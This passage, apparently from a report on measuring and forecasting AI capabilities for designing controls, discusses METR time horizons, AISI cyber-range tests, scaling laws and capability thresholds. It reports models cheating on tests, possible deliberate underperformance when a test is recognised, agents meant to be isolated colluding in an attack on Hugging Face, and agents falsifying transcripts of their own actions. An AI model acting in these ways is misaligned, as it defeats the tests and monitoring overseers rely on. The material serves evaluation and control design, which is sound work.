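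The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, so their scores can be compared fairly. For designing a control, the higher score is safer to use, because people using the model through OpenAI's own service can presumably switch on the same features. Comparing scores across harnesses is a common mistake. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with a Standard harness score of 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how much the earlier model gained from similar features. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed the settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

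### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that AISI has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep pace with the models. One is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

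Each version had only ten attempts. If both had the same true success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Completing the second network is probably better evidence that the newer version had improved. Even ten failures in a row would not have ruled out a dangerous ability, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all ten.

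A system that can keep trying can also be dangerous at a lower success rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. But attempts at the same task may not be independent. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks near the limit of its ability, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would probably help only on the tasks with mixed results.

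A spending limit in a test also limits the capability that the test can reveal, and an attacker may have more to spend. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results as it spent more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so success on them does not show that the model could take over a well-defended network. A company whose main control is good monitoring still has to find out whether the model can get past it.

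### How METR measures a time horizon

On the specification sheet, the row for unaided work is in hours of a skilled person's time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure in this unit, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

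$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 10 hours and $b$ is 1. The model should then complete 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and 10% of tasks that take 90 hours. A manager who wants to hand work over to the model needs the figure for high reliability. Someone guarding against theft should also worry about the 90-hour tasks, since one success in ten may be enough.

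The curve assumes that task difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

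The human times are also uncertain. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a designer can trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate.

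The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many of the old ones. The estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

### Three answers for one model

To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but does not take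 the 12 hours literally. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty in June, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) gave three estimates:

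| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that interval rules out very little. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

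A designer can use these numbers for different purposes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much legitimate work the model can do. But a model that gets around the restrictions in a test has shown a skill that could defeat a control built on restrictions, and the specification sheet should list that skill separately.

### Tidy tasks and real work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents measurements that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. One of the judgement tasks was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations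 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long argued that METR's tasks were too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks were unlike real software work and that the human completion times came from a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scorable tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that AI does far worse on the messy work inside companies.

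OpenAI's own figures partly support this. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring the training of models but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

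These rates are hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week unless real work differs a great deal from the test. METR agrees that it does, since its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

A benchmark score can therefore underestimate what a system can do while overestimating how well it will perform in an office. Which error matters more depends on the threat. Breaking into a computer resembles METR's tidy tasks, because the attacker can check immediately whether the attack has worked. Persuading a managing director to approve a series of bad purchases does not resemble them, so a time horizon for software tasks is poor evidence of whether a system could do it.

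### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements depend on the model doing its best, which it may not do if it recognises the test. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but this does not show that the model deliberately underperformed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi warns users about deliberate underperformance in a later OpenAI model, but the warning is based on impressions from use rather than an experiment.

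A model that hides a skill lowers $e$ in the calculation for the contract test, and the testers may not notice. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but not of deliberate underperformance. The purchasing company could compare the test results with the contracts the system drafts in everyday work. If the everyday contracts were much better, the company would have good reason to distrust the test. A match would be less informative, because everyday work may never require the skill in question.

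METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether such a model has improved or is evading detection, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

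### Agents meant to work alone

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The group achieved things that no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

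A specification based on OpenAI's intentions would have assumed no connections between agents. Even a perfect measurement of what one isolated agent could do would then have been a poor guide to what the group could do. Suppose a project needs ten separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. The chance that a single agent makes all ten is $10^{-20}$. With 1,200 agents that cannot communicate, the chance that at least one of them makes all ten is at most 1,200 times larger, which is still negligible. If the agents share everything they find, the chance that the group has all ten is over 99.9%. Real discoveries often depend on one another, so this example exaggerates the effect of the connections.

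Isolation is therefore an assumption to record, like the assumption that MILTON has no other route to the road equipment. An agent using information that only another agent could have had would be one sign that isolation had failed. The upper end of the range for connections should be the number of agents that could come into contact, even if the operator intends to connect only a few. If the purchasing company ran 100 copies, it should plan for each to be in contact with the other 99.

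The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The purchasing company's reviewer works from a log that the system sends, so the sheet should also record whether the system could alter that log.

The investigators acknowledge that their data left out a small fraction of the communication. The volume of material also forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts could therefore be somewhat wrong, but the lesson for a specification would be the same if 600 agents had been in contact.

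### What evaluators have changed

Some changes since then are simple. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labelled, so that a designer can see how much a score depends on the set-up. METR's longer tasks help it find a model's limit, and its judgement tasks test skills that automatic scoring tends to miss.

Outside evaluators have also gained earlier access to some models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, that covered three unreleased models. Testing a model before release gives designers more time to prepare controls for public use. It helps less with controls on internal use, because Anthropic's staff were already working with the company's most capable internal model.

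Companies attach conditions to the access they give evaluators. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result. Control designers outside these companies may have to allow for a wider range of capabilities than the evaluators would, because outsiders cannot check the evaluators' evidence.

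METR also wants independent researchers to investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, they would try to find out, for example, which safeguards were active, whether copies of the model worked together, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. Researchers can't answer any of these questions from a capability score. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so if an incident happened during a two-month testing period, the results might not arrive before the planned release.

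## Forecasting capabilities that no system has yet shown

The purchasing company can test the best system now on sale, but it expects to buy its next one in two years, so it needs forecasts to fill in the upper ends of its specification sheet. It could extend a measured trend, ask experts or work from a detailed scenario. Forecasters have used all three methods often enough to leave a record of typical errors, which a designer should know before relying on the forecasts.

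### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Developers measure its error with a quantity called loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Classical scaling laws, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), relate the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the compute, meaning the total amount of calculation in training. For compute $C$, a common form is

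$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by 11%. A developer can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 1,000, such as the "not" in "the buyer shall not be liable", decides whether a contract protects the company. If a new model gives the right token a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%, the average loss falls by only about 0.002. The model has gone from usually getting the clause wrong to usually getting it right, but someone watching the loss would notice almost nothing. *Neural Neural Scaling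 Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy on individual tasks may rise steadily, level off or even fall as training inputs grow, while the loss follows a smooth curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of score. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can make steady improvement look sudden. With partial credit, the same models often improve smoothly.

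In the harmful 50-step plan discussed earlier, for example, a model that completed each step 80% of the time would finish the plan in about 0.001% of attempts, and one that completed each step 90% of the time would finish it in about 0.5%. A tester who scored only the whole plan would probably see no successes from either model, and then see what looked like a new ability once a model reached 99% per step. Counting completed steps would have given the tester some warning.

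Schaeffer's argument doesn't rule out sudden harm, because an all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of harm. A burglar who opens nine of the ten locks on a vault takes nothing. The argument is useful mainly because it suggests what to measure before the jump. AISI's testers, for instance, could track how many of the 32 steps in their simulated network attack each new model completes, but they could not do this for an attack that nobody has thought of.

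### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to predict how well larger models will do on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to loss. Linear scaling laws fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

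*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more success under tighter conditions. The study covered 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and analysed results on 12 popular benchmarks. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, a simple power law described how the logarithm of accuracy changed with the training budget.

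Hu and colleagues used a neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on data from openly available models to extrapolate each model's results as a time series. Its mean absolute error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Task scores may be fairly predictable for a developer that trains a series of similar models in the same way. They are harder to predict for an outsider comparing models from several companies, because companies differ in what they do after the main training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly. The purchasing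 company won't know how its supplier trains the next system, so it should expect larger errors than those in the controlled experiments.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An error of two percentage points is acceptable when the company wants to know what share of contracts a system will draft well, but far too large for a behaviour that would be disastrous even once in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for such cases. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while its users may send billions a day, so a failure can easily appear only after release.

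The method relies on the fact that a request that fails to produce harmful output once may still produce it occasionally. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test request, then look at how the probability for the most dangerous request grows as they include more requests. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst of $n$ requests, their assumption is roughly

$$-\log Q(n) \approx k\,n^{-\beta}$$

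where they fit $k$ and $\beta$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in $10^6$ tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests would produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

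To test this, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst result in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst request were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasting too low is worse for safety than forecasting too high, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test results.

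The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but an attacker who learns from failure will send different ones. The forecasts also cover only a model that already exists, not the next one. They can, however, extend a test result to a different operating mode. At 150 actions an hour, the purchasing system takes 300,000 actions in a 2,000-hour working year, 300 times as many as in a test of 1,000. At 15,000 an hour, it takes 30 million, which is 30,000 times as many as in the test, but Jones and colleagues checked their method over at most a thousandfold increase.

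### A year's growth from 12 hours

For the length of unaided work, the designer can extend METR's time horizon, the length of task in a skilled person's time that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To project the horizon to February 2027, the designer has to choose a growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America describes METR's plot as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the 131-day figure.

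The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the same model's time horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon after a year, from 12 hours | From 7 hours 11 minutes |
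|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models from 2019 to 2025 | 39 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 months | Newsroom America's account of METR's plot | 96 hours | 57 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 table, models since 2024 | 206 hours | 123 hours |

After one year, the fastest growth rate gives a horizon about five times as long as the slowest. The published confidence interval for the starting point, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of about 12. Better measurement of today's model would therefore improve a one-year forecast more than better knowledge of the growth rate would. For a two-year forecast, knowing the growth rate better would help more, because the horizons given by the fastest and slowest rates then differ by a factor of 27.

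All three rates depend on how the horizons are measured. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimated horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 89-day figure predates this correction, so it is probably a little too short.

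There is another reason to doubt that the 89-day rate will last. METR's estimates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were around 6 minutes, so part of the growth since then was in the range up to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of compute could slow it down.

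*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The slowdown was not obvious by November 2026. Faisal cites a report that METR's update that month gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. But Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would have predicted. A designer concerned with messy office work should give Naam's figures more weight than one concerned with hacking.

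### Testing the trend against the past

A designer can check a forecasting method by pretending not to know what happened next. METR's January 2026 table makes this possible with two models measured on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, in November. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for November would have been

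$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 was measured at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. The forecast was less than half that value and fell below the interval. The two measurements imply a doubling time of about 113 days over that period.

In 2025, the researchers who estimated the 207-day doubling time noticed that growth might have sped up. Using only models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days. That rate would have given a forecast of 225 minutes, which is inside the interval but still well below 320. A designer in early 2025 who used the two rates as the ends of a range would have planned for 150 to 225 minutes. The best estimate nine months later was outside that range, so the fastest rate seen so far is a poor upper limit.

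This is only one comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval ran from 32 to 106 minutes. With a starting point of 106 minutes, even the slow rate would have given 264 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, describes a larger test that fits the trend to models released before a cut-off date and compares it with later models. The paper warns that such a test cannot validate the trend's future path.

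Forecasters who know the data well can also make this kind of error. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, the growth rate since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of that year. A month later, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### How expert panels have done

A panel can forecast events for which there is no trend to extrapolate, such as whether a law will pass or a company will change how it uses AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel surveyed in November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). The median expert expected the best score by any model on a set of hard programming problems to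 be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In September 2025, it had also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The miss on the programming question was smaller than it sounds. A reader noted in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two, so three problems separated a good forecast from one that looked four years too slow. The panelists also disagreed with each other. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, which a designer would not have known from the median alone.

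Choosing a different kind of forecaster may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluated forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Panels do revise their views, though. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a survey from April and May and found that, over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

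Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had overestimated it, though it did not suggest that forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. An older review by the funder Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in AI forecasts from a tournament on Metaculus, a prediction website, but the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Forecasts that are unbiased on average can still be of little use in designing a particular control.

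### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research, and ends with AI far beyond human ability by late 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses can be valuable even if any particular one is unlikely.

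The AI 2027 scenario contains dates and numbers, so the AI Futures Project could grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of software repair problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
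| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% depends on how they combined the measures. Giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, and the writers did not want those to dominate. They also found an error in their published graph of coding time horizons. Real progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace their model actually implied. The writers graded their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results so that others could check them.

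The median expert on the panel underestimated progress on the programming problems, while the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress overall. The forecasts probably differed partly because of who made them. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive predictions about benchmarks, and the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected human-level AI early. The two forecasts also concerned different quantities, so averaging them would not cancel the errors.

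A designer also cannot assume that scenarios always predict events too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that some events in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, happened sooner than he had predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025.

Whether a control is ready in time can depend on the direction of the error. Suppose a scenario puts a dangerous capability 12 months away and a monitoring program takes 18 months to build. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the capability would arrive after about 18 and a half months, just after the program was finished. At the scenario's full pace, the company would have no monitoring for the first six months after the capability arrived. The grading is therefore a weak reason for delay.

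### What to enter on the specification sheet

A trend can supply a range for a quantity already on the sheet. If the doubling time were 89 days instead of four months, the upper end of the purchasing company's range for unaided work would rise from 64 hours to about 295. The company should apply such growth rates to its own trial instead of copying METR's hours, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found signs that time horizons differ by a large factor between fields. The higher figure would not change any of the company's controls, because it already plans to stop the system for inspection every few hours.

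The company could ask a panel of ten experienced buyers and AI researchers to estimate the chance that a system on sale in two years will draft contracts too skilfully for the company's reviewer to check. If their median estimate was 20%, the company would keep its reviewer, because the outside lawyers become cheaper only above 30%. But if the panel had underestimated progress and the true chance was 40%, keeping the reviewer would cost an expected $100,000 a year more than hiring the lawyers. The company should ask the panel for the reasons behind the highest estimates before it relies on the median.

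A scenario can suggest a possibility that nobody had listed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain frequently updates its models, and the grading suggests that real companies have moved in this direction. The 13 properties on the sheet do not include how often a supplier replaces its model. If the purchasing company's supplier did so every month, a six-week contract test would always describe a system no longer in use. The company could add this to the sheet and ask for notice of each change, whether or not the rest of the scenario came true.

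Forecasting cannot show that a list of possibilities is complete. Trends require existing measurements, panellists answer only the questions they receive, and scenarios contain only what their writers imagined. In January 2026, a designer could have had a perfect forecast of every model's time horizon for the year and still not have listed the possibility that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents would exchange messages.

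## Fixing in advance which capability triggers which control

The purchasing company's forecasts give it ranges, but no date it can safely plan around. It can instead make a conditional commitment, a promise that if a system reaches a stated capability, a stated control must be in place. For example, the company could decide that if its reviewer misses more than four of 40 flaws in contracts a new system has drafted, outside lawyers must check every contract before anyone signs it. A manager who expects such a system next spring and one who expects it in ten years can both agree to this rule, because it doesn't depend on when the system arrives.

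The company also has to decide who will judge the test and what happens if the lawyers are not available yet. Without an answer to the second question, the commitment is only a plan. AI developers call the stated capability a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

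### How three companies word their commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds, which the table summarizes.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without people |
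| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

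A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet the Critical standard, it has to "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

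OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's capability. If a model deliberately underperforms, staff can replace its score with a cautious upper estimate. They have to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In an earlier version of the framework, a model that reached an alert threshold would trigger a response plan, which a body such as the AGI Safety Council had to approve.

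Anthropic has moved away from this pattern. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies mainly on a roadmap of safety goals and published Risk Reports. Anthropic announced in April that an independent trust that helps govern the company can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

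An early warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to build the control. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at capability $X$, and that preparing the control and waiting for the next test take $L$ months in total. Capability doubles every $d$ months, and tests understate it by a factor $g$, because testers rarely get the most out of a model. When a test shows the level $A$, the true level is $gA$, and $L$ months later it will be $gA \times 2^{L/d}$. To keep this from exceeding $X$, the company has to set the alarm at

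$$A = \frac{X}{g \times 2^{L/d}}$$

For example, if the control takes six months to build and the company tests every three months, $L$ is nine months. If $g$ is 2 and capability doubles every four months, the divisor is about 9.5, so the alarm should be set at roughly a tenth of the danger level. If capability doubles every seven months, the divisor is about 4.9 and the alarm should be set at about a fifth. Both divisors are well above the corresponding safety factor for small aeroplanes, which is 1.5. If the danger begins when the AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the company should act when tests show it can do tasks of about four hours in the first case and eight in the second.

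The formula assumes steady growth, a constant understatement and a control that works once it is ready. It also needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the time horizon, rather than a score capped at 100%. $X$ is probably the hardest number to supply, because the company has to know the level at which its present control fails, which is what the specification sheet was meant to determine.

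The formula can also be used to work out how long a pause would have to last. Suppose a test today shows ten hours, with the same understatement and a four-month doubling time. The true figure is 20 hours, so the system will reach 40 in four months, but the control will not be ready for six months. The company would have to hold its newest systems back for two months or restrict what people could do with them. Shortening $L$ would make such a pause less likely, because the company could set the alarm twice as high for every four months it saved.

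A company that makes a conditional commitment does not have to predict when a capability will arrive, but it still has to estimate how fast capability is growing. If it does not know whether capability doubles every four months or every seven, it will either set its warning too late to prepare the controls or pay for them before it needs them.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026

In late 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated that model very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and warned that capability would probably keep rising rapidly. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: professional hacking puzzles, 34 web applications with real flaws, and 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI had set a "canary threshold" for each test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first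 model to pass all three.

OpenAI did not regard this as proof. The puzzles have scripted solutions, and the simulated networks lack the defences of a well-protected company. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the outside firm Irregular. OpenAI still applied the High controls because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The evidence that the new model had reached the High threshold was uneven. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On the web applications, which OpenAI used to test consistency, that model scored 87% and the new one 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 applications, so they differed by about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck. The gap was larger on the simulated attacks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

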